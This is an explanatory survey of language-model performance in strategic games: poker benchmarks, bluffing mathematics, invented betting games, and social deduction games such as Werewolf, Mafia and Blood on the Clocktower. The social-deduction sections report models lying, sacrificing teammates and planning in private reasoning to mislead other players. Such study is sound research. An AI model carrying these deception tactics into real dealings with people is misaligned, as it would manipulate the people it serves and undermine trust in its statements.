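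The researchers scored costs against two reference points. A score of 0 means the costs equal those of a simple rule that orders up to a fixed stock level every week and ignores all warning signs. A score of 1 means they equal those of a program that applies Bayes' rule to the same weekly reports, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action from a short menu.

The four models each identified between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week of onset, but their scores ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23. Two did worse overall than the rule that did not use the signs, even though they identified problems slightly faster than the other two.

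The models sometimes noticed a problem and did too little about it. In scenarios with long port delays and rising demand, every model ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the bad weeks it had correctly diagnosed, although the weeks that were bad enough to notice were also the hardest to handle. But the two lowest-scoring models ran out least often in diagnosed weeks, and their records suggest that they spent more on protection than it was worth.

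Shipping a unit by sea costs $4 and takes three weeks, flying it in costs $15, and a missed sale costs $20. If an extra unit's only benefit is that it might prevent a missed sale, flying it in is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the sale without it is above 75%. A manager who correctly writes "the port is congested" still has to estimate that probability to decide whether to fly the unit in.

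Naming a problem is therefore a weaker test of belief than it seems. The reference program was given the true probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the models got only a description in words, so missing information may explain part of why they scored below 1. It can't explain a score below 0, because the simple rule didn't use the warning signs at all. The hidden factors followed a fixed course whatever the models ordered, so the models lost this money without anyone trying to exploit them.

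## Staying unpredictable when information is hidden

Unlike the stock managers in STOCKTAKE, a poker player has an opponent studying their choices, and every bet can reveal something about the player's cards. Suppose a player bets with strong cards and checks (declines to bet) with weak ones. Each choice makes sense when the hand is considered alone, since a weak hand usually loses if someone calls the bet. But an opponent who notices the pattern will fold whenever the player bets, so the strong hands will win only what was already in the pot. The remedy is to bet with some weak hands too, and the right number can be found with a little algebra.

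### How often to bluff

Take the last round of betting, with P chips in the pot. One player bets B chips. The other can fold, which gives up the pot, or call by matching the bet, after which the better hand wins everything. The caller has a middling hand that beats a bluff but loses to a strong hand. If a share x of the bets are bluffs, calling earns an average of

x(P + B) − (1 − x)B

because a call wins P + B against a bluff and loses B otherwise. Folding earns zero. The caller is therefore indifferent between the two when

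x = B / (P + 2B)

The value of x is 25% for a bet of half the pot, one third for a bet the size of the pot, and 40% for a bet of twice the pot. It rises with the size of the bet because a caller who risks more has to catch bluffs more often to break even. The caller should always fold if the bettor bluffs less often than this, and always call if the bettor bluffs more often.

The same reasoning determines how often the caller should call. A bluff wins P if the caller folds and loses B if the caller calls, so it breaks even when the caller calls P/(P + B) of the time, which is half the time for a pot-sized bet.

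This example shows how much a bettor loses by never bluffing. The pot holds 100 chips, and the bettor can either bet 100 or check. The bettor is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and always bets the unbeatable hands. If the bettor also bluffs with half of the worthless hands, one bet in three is a bluff. The table shows the bettor's average winnings in chips.

| Plan for worthless hands | Caller calls half the time | Caller knows the plan and responds |
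|---|---|---|
| Bluff with half of them | 75 | 75 |
| Never bluff | 75 | 50 |
| Always bluff | 75 | 50 |

A player who never bluffs loses a third of these winnings once the caller notices and starts folding to every bet, because the unbeatable hands then win 100 chips each instead of an average of 150. But against a caller who keeps calling half the time, all three plans earn the same, so never bluffing loses nothing until an opponent responds to it.

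The example also shows why it isn't enough to look for the best action with the present hand. When the caller calls half the time, bluffing with a worthless hand and checking it are both worth zero on average, so the worthless hand alone gives no reason to bluff half the time. The player bluffs that often so that opponents will call later bets made with unbeatable hands.

### Planning for every possible hand

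Brown and Sandholm designed Pluribus, their 2019 poker program, to take those other hands into account. It first computed a complete strategy by playing against copies of itself. After each practice hand, it estimated how much better the alternative actions would have done, and it raised the probability of those that would have done well. During a real game it refined this strategy in three steps:

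1. Estimate how likely each player, including itself, would be to hold each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands, judging only by the betting so far.
2. Work out how to play every one of its own possible hands, balancing them so that its actions give away as little as possible.
3. Look up the hand it actually holds and pick an action at random with the probabilities from step 2.

Its real cards affected only the last step. Playing against five professionals at a time for 10,000 hands, Pluribus won about 5 big blinds per hundred hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets, and players use it as a unit of stakes.)

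A language model usually gets its own two cards in the prompt and has to name one action. It could go through the same three steps in its chain of thought, but the task doesn't require it to.

### Choosing the odds and sticking to them

A player who wants to mix has to choose the right probabilities and then follow them. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested these two abilities separately. The first test used a simple game with no cards. In one version the prizes, in dollars, were as follows, with Row's prize given first:

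| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top only half the time, even though the $80 prize makes it tempting, because this makes Column indifferent between Left and Right. Column responds to the $80 prize by playing Left only one time in eight. If Row always plays Top, Column can always play Right and earn $20 instead of the equilibrium average of $15, while Row's average falls from $18.75 to $10.

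Foster tested three open models and three from large developers (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), none of them its developer's strongest model. When they reasoned in writing, all six chose Top in at least 95% of their replies in games with these payoff ratios. People chose Top 96% of the time in an earlier experiment.

Some of the models worked out the right mix. In the sample of replies Foster read, all 16 from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8 calculated the equilibrium probabilities before arguing for a single action. In one reply, the model wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then added "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top. Picking one action is defensible because the prompt described a one-time decision, and a single choice can't be a mixture. But nearly every copy of the model makes the same choice, which makes it predictable, as Maloo expected,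 though people were predictable too.

The second test had no opponent. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as two thirds, and the other letter the rest of the time. With unequal probabilities, the reasoning models chose the likelier letter almost every time, and showing them their earlier choices didn't make their play random. With equal probabilities, five of the six models switched letters in at least 80% of consecutive decisions, a pattern an opponent can also exploit.

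A random-number tool largely fixed the second problem. The average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less for every model, which is close to what chance alone would produce. The tool was optional in the game, though. Haiku and Luna used it most of the time, and Foster found no significant gain for an opponent who had studied their earlier choices. Against the other four, such an opponent earned 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium. Gemma used the tool in only 7% of the decisions in which Row had an unusually large prize. A developer can therefore easily give a model the means to randomise, but the model may still not use it when it should.

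### Playing a near-perfect opponent

Full-scale poker requires players to randomize their actions in a vast number of situations. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), 14 language models each played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The models got a text description of the hand so far and had no calculators or other tools.

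Luck still has a large effect on results over 5,000 hands. GPT-5.4 won 29.05 big blinds per hundred hands, but its official score is −17.84 after a correction for luck called AIVAT, which is possible because the researchers know the program's strategy. AIVAT first replaces the program's actual cards with an average over all the hands it could have held, which reduces GPT-5.4's winnings to 5.52. It then subtracts 9.59 for lucky cards and 13.77 because the program's random choices happened to favor GPT-5.4. According to Provost and colleagues, the method needs only a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

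| Player | Big blinds per hundred hands, adjusted for luck |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | −57.5 |
| Folding every hand | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| Random actions | −284.9 |

GPT-4 lost twice as much as a player who folds every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost about as much as Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker competition. GTO Wizard AI had beaten Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands in 2022. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per hundred hands, but they play against other people, so that figure isn't directly comparable.

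The two results for GPT-5.4 bear on Maloo's premise that greater intelligence alone won't help. The model and presumably its training were the same, but reasoning reduced its losses by more than two thirds. Later models have lost slightly less. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports −13.2 for GPT-5.5 and −17.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 with an ordinary prompt, and smaller losses when the prompt includes rules written by poker experts. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3 is within the margin of error.

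Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit, which overstates the chance of a flush. Older models made worse errors. GPT-4 once wrote that the table showed five fives, which is impossible with a single deck.

The models also mixed their actions too little. After an opening bet, GPT-5.3 raised again with only its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so an opponent could infer from a raise that it had a very strong hand. The researchers attribute this to the models looking for the best action with one hand without considering the whole range of hands that they or their opponent might hold.

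This second weakness probably accounts for little or none of the losses in the table. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A value mistake, such as calling a large bet with a hopeless hand, loses chips even against an equilibrium player. A frequency mistake is taking an action from the equilibrium strategy too often or too rarely. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponent, just as the caller in the bluffing example calls half the time whatever the bettor does. It therefore never punishes frequency mistakes, and the benchmark measures only value mistakes.

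An opponent who did adapt could win more, so GPT-5.3's loss of about 16 big blinds per hundred hands is only a lower bound on its exploitability. Provost and colleagues think the models are "likely highly exploitable" but did not test this.

The prompt may have discouraged mixing. The instruction was to maximise winnings against a program that approximates equilibrium, and a player gains nothing by mixing against such an opponent. A model that ignored its frequencies was therefore arguably following instructions. To find out whether models can protect themselves, researchers would have to tell them that their opponent is looking for patterns, and provide an opponent that does.

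GTO Wizard also sells poker study tools built around this program, so it benefits commercially if general-purpose assistants lose to the program. But the company lets other researchers run their own matches against it, so they can check the results.

### Ranking models against each other

Letting models play one another takes fewer resources, but the results mean something different. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) had 17 models play about 20,000 hands at ten-player tables. GPT-5.2, which played many hands and bet steadily, came first, while Gemini 3 Flash, which was much more cautious, came third. The results were noisy, and a model that won with one seating order went out early with another.

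Such a ranking doesn't show whether the winner plays well, because a model can rank high mainly by taking chips from weak players. Vals AI describes Llama 4 Maverick, for example, as playing many hands, rarely betting and often folding after it had put chips in. With ten players, equilibrium play isn't guaranteed to be safe, so there is no obvious standard to compare the winner with.

The largest comparison of this kind is more recent. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe an evaluation by Google DeepMind and its sister company Kaggle, in which 39 models played 147,015 matches across ten games. In poker, 28 models played two-player matches of 100 hands, and the organisers reused the same cards with the seats swapped to reduce luck. GPT-6 Astra came first with a rating of 439, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (417) and GPT-5.5 (412). Ratings turn into predicted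 results through the formula

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two models' ratings. Only the difference matters. Adding 100 points to every rating would change no prediction, so the ratings can't show how far even the best model is from equilibrium play.

The ratings are also hard to compare between games. According to them, GPT-6 Astra should score about 95% against o3 in chess but only 65% in poker. Luck helps the weaker player in a 100-hand poker match, even with reused cards, so the gap in poker skill may be larger than the ratings suggest. The lower poker score may therefore be weaker evidence than it appears for Maloo's view that progress carries over poorly from chess to poker.

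Rankings of this kind can also stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) points out that models that all play near equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game will break even with one another. Models that share a weakness may likewise get similar ratings if none of them exploits it.

In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues avoid part of the mixing problem by having models write poker programs, which then play each other. A program can draw random numbers and specify in advance how to play every hand. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs did best, and the top models' programs tended to play a balanced or aggressive style. The benchmark tests whether a model can design a strategy, which is easier to check than whether it follows one from hand to hand.

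### Games that no model has studied

Poker strategy fills books and forums, so a model may play well from memory. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by using software to invent two-player betting games and write their rulebooks. One game uses eight cards and deals three to each player. Between rounds of betting, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. If either player holds a pair, both then secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff. At the end, a hand scores the sum of its cards, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for every king.

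Twelve models played 50 such games against one another, for a total of 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal, and the models then swapped seats and played again under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with results too close to rank. Llama 3.3 70B finished about three chips per game behind them, where a typical stake was ten chips per player. The gap between the best and worst models was larger in the more complex games, especially those where a good move depends on what happens later in the deal.

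Because many of the invented games are small, the researchers could also compare the models with equilibrium play. They solved 27 of them and had ten models play against the solutions. The five strongest models nearly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. GPT-6 Astra chose an action that lost no value in 99.1% of its decisions.

That is far better than the results against GTO Wizard AI, but real poker is much larger than any of the solved games. The researchers could also score decisions in only two of the 16 hardest games. As the bluffing example shows, a player can break even against an equilibrium player without randomising. The models rarely randomised, and the strongest gave the same answer almost every time.

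Shadarevian and colleagues estimated that an opponent who knew the strongest models' habits would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal, compared with 0.13 against the weakest. They assumed that the models play the equilibrium strategy in their other moves, so these estimates may be too low. Still, they suggest that players who avoid value mistakes don't lose much by being predictable in small games.

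Another experiment distinguished knowing an opponent's strategy from being able to use that knowledge. Models played against fixed programs, sometimes with the program's full strategy in the prompt. In five solved games, the researchers scored play from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best.

| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
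| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 reflect chance. When told the strategy, the two newer models responded almost perfectly, while Llama did no better than before. Llama's result resembles what Sobotka and colleagues found when they wrote beliefs into the prompts of older open models. The newer models showed almost no gap between belief and action in games of this size. A single deal gave them little chance to learn how the program played, so their lower scores with a hidden strategy don't show a failure of inference.

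Skill carried over well to other unfamiliar games. The models' ranking in the 50 games almost perfectly matched their ranking in ten newly generated ones (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order). It also closely matched their ranking across six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation (0.95). Games similar to well-known forms of poker were no better than others at reproducing the ranking, so memorised poker strategy is unlikely to explain it.

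The researchers also compared these results with LMArena, a leaderboard based on which model's answers people prefer. After adjusting for LMArena scores, strength in the 50 games still predicted success in the six new ones (a partial correlation of 0.90). With only ten models, the estimate is very uncertain, and the true value could be as low as 0.34. Still, the result is direct evidence that people's preferences for a model's text don't fully reflect how well it plays.

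The results of the ten-game evaluation are more mixed. Most of its games are familiar, such as chess, checkers and poker. Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking, although it came last in one game and had not played poker. Google, which makes Gemini, helped run the evaluation, but wins and losses in these games don't depend on a judge's opinion.

Some models did far better at one game than at another:

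| Model | Chess rank (of 39) | Poker rank (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | 12 |

Across the 28 models that played both games, the rank correlation between the published ratings is only about 0.34, or about 0.58 without the two Gemini models. This fits Maloo's distinction between chess-like and poker-like skill, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor poker result is harder to explain that way. The model was among the leaders in GENSTRAT's betting games, which also involve hidden cards and bluffing, so the result can't simply be due to an inability to handle hidden information. The 100-hand format or the way the organisers presented the game may partly explain it.

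The higher correlations in GENSTRAT come partly from its choice of models, which ranged from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-6 Astra. A gap that wide will show up in almost any game. Its games also share one engine and one style of rulebook. Someone choosing between two leading models for a task with hidden information would therefore learn little from their chess ratings, and would learn more by testing them on something much closer to the task.

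## Hidden roles: lying and detecting lies

Werewolf and Mafia are social deduction games, party games in which some players have secret roles and the others try to identify them through talk and votes. Players bluff in words, without putting chips at risk as a poker player does. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) describes Werewolf as a game between an informed minority, the werewolves, and an uninformed majority, the villagers. In *Werewolf Arena* (2024), an early benchmark for language models, two werewolves face six villagers, including a seer and a doctor. Every night, the werewolves secretly pick a victim, the seer learns whether one player is a werewolf, and the doctor tries to protect someone. Every day, the survivors argue and then vote to eliminate a player. The villagers win by eliminating both werewolves, and the werewolves win once the villagers no longer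 outnumber them.

Talk matters only if it changes these choices. A villager who makes a brilliant speech against an innocent player has helped the werewolves.

### What a claim is worth

Suppose seven people are playing Mafia, with two mafia, one detective and four villagers. Each night the detective learns whether one other player is mafia. On the first morning, Dana announces that she is the detective and that Max is mafia. A villager deciding whether to believe her knows that the other six players include one detective and two mafia, so before Dana spoke there was a one in six chance that she was the detective and a one in three chance that she was mafia.

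How strong Dana's claim is as evidence depends on who else would make it. A detective who checks a random player finds a mafia member one time in three. If the detective then speaks up 90% of the time, the chance of hearing such a speech from a real detective is 30%. Suppose a mafia member would make the same speech 15% of the time and a villager never would. Because there are twice as many mafia as detectives, Dana is now equally likely to be either. Her claim has raised the chance that she is the detective from 17% to 50%, but also the chance that she is mafia from 33% to 50%.

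Later evidence then separates the two explanations:

| Evidence | Probability if Dana is the detective | Probability if Dana is mafia | Chance that Dana is the detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 17% |
| She claims to be the detective and accuses Max | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Nobody else claims to be the detective | 100% | 20% | 83% |
| The players vote Max out, and he was mafia | 100% | 10% | 98% |

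The last row assumes that a lying Dana would accuse her own teammate only 10% of the time. If she would do it half the time, learning that Max is guilty raises the listener's belief only to 91%. If she would always do it, the belief stays at 83%, because mafia members know who is guilty just as well as a detective. If Max turns out to be innocent, Dana was certainly lying.

A liar's story therefore has to fit both past and future evidence, whereas new facts can't contradict a detective who tells the truth. Dana's claim must be consistent with what she has already said and how she has voted. It must also remain believable if the real detective speaks up or Max's role is discovered, and it must fit the further results she will have to invent every morning.

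### Conspiracies in Blood on the Clocktower

In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes having language models play a more elaborate game of this kind, Blood on the Clocktower. Evil players, led by one called the Demon, start out knowing who their teammates are, while good players don't know who is on which side. Every player has a role with its own power, and many of the powers provide information. The players vote on an execution each day, and the Demon kills someone each night. The good team must execute the Demon before evil kills them all. The game's rules can make some of the good team's information false even when nobody is lying.

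Patel spent about $20,000 on 386 games. In each game, copies of one model played the whole good team and copies of another played the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. It was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies it would win about 92% of their games. If each model plays both sides equally often, a 92% average requires winning at least 84% of games on each side, so Astra could not have reached that average by lying well but detecting lies badly.

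In *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, Blanco (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models performed almost equally well on the evil team. OpenAI's advantage came from the good team, where its models were more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. Blanco also reports that Astra led GPT-5.4, a model from March, by 580 points, which implies a 97% win rate.

In one game that Patel describes, Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that gets information about who might be evil. A teammate whose power worked even after death privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The town executed the teammate, and a good player whose role let it learn the identity of executed players confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and evil won.

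This case is like Dana's accusation of Max, with the Demon in Dana's place. The confirmation showed that the accuser knew something, but the Demon knew it too. The good players apparently gave too little weight to the possibility that the Demon was sacrificing a teammate. They had a specific reason to consider it, since the evil team loses relatively little when a dead teammate's power continues to work.

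In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6, and the good team had correctly identified the Demon. One evil player had a secret power to become the new Demon if the old one died, so she supported executing the Demon. She added that if the game continued afterward, the town should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. That player really was the Saint, and executing the Saint makes the good team lose immediately.

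The condition sounded fair because the Demon's death normally ends the game. If the game went on, the town would conclude that it had executed the wrong player and that the supposed Saint had misled it. The evil player knew the game would go on for another reason, and wrote in her private reasoning that the "town wouldn't have any way to know." The Saint accepted the deal, and the dying Demon used its last words to hold the town to it. Besides keeping her story consistent, the evil player had to foresee a piece of evidence and persuade the others in advance to misread it.

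Patel chose these games because they were striking, so they show that models can produce such plans, but not how often models do so or how often the plans fail. Other researchers can count both, because the project's website has 538 games with every player's reasoning, according to Blanco.

The 92% is a prediction from ratings, which are based on games against all opponents, and 386 games is a small sample. If ten models had shared those games equally, each pair would have met only eight or nine times. Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, reports a margin of error of 105 points for its top model after 34 matches. A gap of 430 points is probably real, but an experiment of this size can't reliably rank models with similar ratings.

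Patel also sees limits in how well the models plan and reason over a long game. The two published plays are compatible with this, since each began with an opportunity that a role's power had created, and the key steps depended on one or two executions.

### Werewolf on Kaggle's Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle added Werewolf to their public benchmarking site, Game Arena, in February 2026 to test cooperation and to study deception where it could do no harm. A model has to play both sides, so the game tests whether it can both manipulate others and notice manipulation.

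The leaderboard lists each model's "equilibrium rating" and its average cost per game. As *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes, adding near-duplicates can distort Elo ratings, and ratings of this kind are meant to solve that problem. Suppose model A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. With one copy of each, all three win half their games. If someone enters four more copies of B, A wins five games out of six and C only one, although neither has changed. In an equilibrium mixture of opponents, A, B and C each get a weight of one third no matter how many copies enter, so all three keep the same rating.

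Such cycles are plausible in Werewolf, where a style of lying that fools one model may not fool another. Developers also tend to enter several closely related models, so protection against duplicates is useful.

On 22 January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in the ranking. Kelly reports that they used inconsistencies they found in other players' behaviour to build agreement with their teammates. The ranking is older than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so it is weak evidence of which models are best now.

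### The MindGames arena

The largest public competition of this kind took place at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76 teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games. The table gives error rates for the final stage.

| Game | How it works | What it tests | Games with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields, round after round | Predicting an opponent without talking | 8.5% |
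| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | Three players talk, then each secretly cooperates with or betrays each of the others | Building trust and noticing betrayal | 0% |
| Codenames | Two pairs compete. One partner gives a one-word clue to words on a board and the other guesses | Foreseeing how a partner will read a clue | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | Six players, two of them mafia, talk and vote | Keeping up a deception and seeing through one | 50.3% |

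The zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma is partly artificial, because the software replaced every invalid move with cooperation.

The organisers ranked the first three games together and Secret Mafia on its own. Each ranking had a division for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and another without a size limit.

In2AI won both divisions of the three-game ranking with the same model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The team used outcome-based training, first against a mid-sized model prompted with different personalities, then against leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the division without a size limit, In2AI's model beat an entry that used GPT-5 with written instructions by 38.0 points to 37.1. This supports Maloo's emphasis on live opponents, since a small model trained against them kept up with a much larger one. But the training also penalised invalid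 moves, which helped regardless of any insight into opponents. In the small-model division, In2AI's model made an illegal move in 4 of 69 Codenames games, compared with 17 of 69 for the team that finished second.

RLGaming won the small-model division of Secret Mafia. Its 8-billion-parameter model kept notes on each player's likely role and learned to use them by imitating more than 10,000 examples from a larger model. In the team's own tests, the notes alone lowered the win rate from 25% to 16.7%, and adding the training raised it to 45%. In the other division, the main ranking lists Phoebus first, although an appendix also credits another team, Revac, with first place. Phoebus used two agents, one that estimated the probability of each role for each player and one that chose what to say and do. The team reports that this raised its win rate from 15% to 70%.

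### When opponents lose the game for you

The Secret Mafia rankings are hard to trust because so many players broke the rules. The most common error was an invalid move, and in 45 cases an agent tried to protect a player who was already out of the game. RLGaming's winning entry made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but another player made errors in 129 games. In 61 of RLGaming's games, almost half, an opponent's error ended play. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12, leaving little time to lie or catch a liar. Wang and colleagues conclude that a high rank mainly reflects surviving other agents' failures.

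Another common failure was giving away secrets. Mafia agents revealed their teammates when their reasoning ended up in public messages. The team Tungsten prevented this by having the model write private reasoning in a marked block, which the harness removed before sending the rest.

Several teams also found that their models were reluctant to lie outright as mafia, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training on human feedback. Even so, a second set of RLGaming agents, which used a small version of GPT-5, won 88% to 96% of games as mafia in the team's tests, depending on the design. The simplest design won 16% of games as villagers, and the best won 60%.

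The mafia figures are less impressive when compared with random voting, which would let the mafia win about 87% of games if we ignore the doctor's protection. The mafia kill one player on the first night, leaving three villagers and two mafia. If the vote then removes a villager, which happens three times in five, the numbers are level and the mafia win. Otherwise the remaining mafia member kills again, and the next random vote has a one in three chance of finding that player. The villagers therefore win 2/5 × 1/3, or about 13% of games. The simplest agents did hardly better than this as villagers, so the agents playing mafia hardly needed to lie well. The rise from 16% to 60% is much better evidence of skill.

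*WOLF*, by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, also describes models as convincing liars that are poor at detecting lies. It presents a benchmark based on the game Werewolf that measures the two skills separately. Blanco's account of the Clocktower games suggests that the leading developers' models now differ most in how well they detect lies.

### What a win proves

A model can win by reasoning well about the other players, but it can also win because it writes well, has an easy role, faces weak opponents or plays on a team with copies of itself that think alike. Experimental designs differ in which of these explanations they rule out.

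Role advantages are the easiest to remove. Clocktower Radio has two models play mirrored games, so that each takes both sides, and reports the win rates separately. Its top two models in spring 2026 had nearly identical ratings but different records:

| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 ± 105 | 76% | 74% | 34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 ± 101 | 88% | 58% | 26 |

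With so few matches, the difference between the two records could be chance, but a single rating would have hidden it. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* also rates models separately as werewolves and villagers. Each of the seven models in that benchmark played ten matches against every other model, 210 in all, and GPT-5 came first, as The Decoder reported.

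To avoid testing agents against weak opponents, the MindGames organisers have saved a set of highly ranked agents that rarely break the rules. A new agent can play 96 games of Secret Mafia against them, balanced across the roles. Its results will include how often it or its opponents made errors, so readers can tell whether it won through skill or by outlasting opponents who made errors. However, an agent that trains against these fixed opponents could learn to exploit their weaknesses. Something similar happened in the competition, where some agents trained for Colonel Blotto learned little beyond how to counter specific opponents' troop allocations.

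Teams of copies of one model are a particular problem for the Clocktower experiment. Suppose a lie fools each good player 30% of the time. It fools a majority of five players only 16% of the time if they judge it independently, but it fools all five 30% of the time if they are copies that always react alike. Real copies have different private information and won't react identically, but they probably share blind spots that a mixed group would not. Copies on the evil team may also find it easier to agree on a plan, since they will probably like the same proposals. Mixed teams would show how much of the coordination survives with unfamiliar partners. Researchers would have to rotate each model through many such teams to give it its own rating.

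The effect of eloquence is harder to isolate. One MindGames entry, DeceptionNet, estimated each player's role with a small trained network and wrote its messages by filling in templates. Its developer describes its results as competitive, although it did not reach the top three. Good writing may therefore matter less than expected, at least against error-prone opponents. A direct test would have one program rewrite every player's messages in the same plain style. If a model still wins as often, its success must come from what it chooses to say.

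Even then, a player can vote correctly by luck or by following the crowd. Researchers could ask every player for its probabilities after each speech, as in the example with Dana, and check whether these move toward the truth and whether the votes follow them. They could also add a jester, a role in some versions of Mafia that wins by getting voted out. A player who looks suspicious could then be a mafia member failing to hide or a jester trying to get voted out, so a model that always votes for whoever looks guilty will sometimes help the jester win.

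Private reasoning can help show whether a false statement was a lie. *So Long Sucker*, an experiment with the board game of that name, logged each model's private channel as well as its public messages, and found 107 cases in which a model's private thoughts contradicted what it told the other players. But one of the models, GPT-OSS, never used the private channel in 146 games, so the log can't show whether its false statements were deliberate.

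The Clocktower, Game Arena, Foaster and MindGames results all come from models playing other models, so they don't show whether a model could deceive a group of people or catch them lying. Results with people could differ in either direction. In Moore and colleagues' game, hidden preferences hampered o3 much less with people than with a program, but the quiz takers became harder for Claude to mislead. A good test would have one model play both sides over many evenings with the same group of experienced human players, who wouldn't know which player was the model.

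## Alliances, rivals and power over many rounds

In Werewolf, players are assigned to sides before anyone speaks. When three or more parties bargain, they choose sides as they go and can change them later. Because each party has someone else to deal with, its threats to walk away are more believable, and its allies have more reason to fear that it will leave them.

### Dividing 100 among three

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have to divide 100, and any two of them can vote to adopt a division or to replace it later. Ana and Ben start by taking 50 each.

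| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben share equally | 50 | 50 | 0 | Ana and Ben |
| Cleo offers Ana more | 60 | 0 | 40 | Ana and Cleo |
| Ben offers Cleo more | 0 | 50 | 50 | Ben and Cleo |
| Ana offers Ben more | 40 | 60 | 0 | Ana and Ben |

This can go on forever, because whatever the division, two of them can gain by voting for a new one. Someone always has a positive share x, and the other two can vote to take it and gain x/2 each. Even an equal three-way split can be overturned, since any two can cut out the third and take 50 each.

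The same result follows from algebra. If a, b and c are the three shares, no pair can do better only if

a + b ≥ 100, a + c ≥ 100 and b + c ≥ 100

Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 300, so the shares would have to total at least 150, but there is only 100 to divide. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on, and here it is empty. Each one's share depends on who may make proposals, when the voting stops and who trusts whom.

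A veto changes this. If nothing can pass without Ana, Ben and Cleo compete to be her partner, and the only division that no coalition can overturn gives Ana all 100. Ben and Cleo can resist by agreeing not to undercut each other, but Ana has an incentive to tempt one of them away. If all three have a veto, any division they reach is stable, because anyone who would lose from a change can block it. But they may struggle to reach one, since each can hold out for more.

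Leverage also depends on what a party could get elsewhere. Suppose Cleo has an outside offer worth 60. When everyone has to agree, she can insist on at least 60. Under majority voting, the same offer makes her a less attractive partner, because she can't give Ana or Ben more than 40 without making herself worse off. They can safely take 50 each and leave her with her outside offer.

Reputation matters when agents deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose an alliance is worth 10 a round to Ana, and betraying it would gain her 50 once. She comes out ahead by betraying it only if fewer than five rounds remain. If a second partner, also worth 10 a round, would leave her after seeing the betrayal, she comes out ahead only if two or fewer remain. Promises are therefore more reliable when other partners are watching, though a known final round makes them less reliable.

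### Models that have to reach an agreement

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 2,400 episodes, using three models, in which language-model agents formed groups. The agents had preferences about which group to join. A prompting method called Coalition-of-Thought made the groups significantly more stable. Stability measures whether any agent would rather leave its group. This is useful to a developer who wants a team to stay together, but it doesn't show whether a particular agent got good terms.

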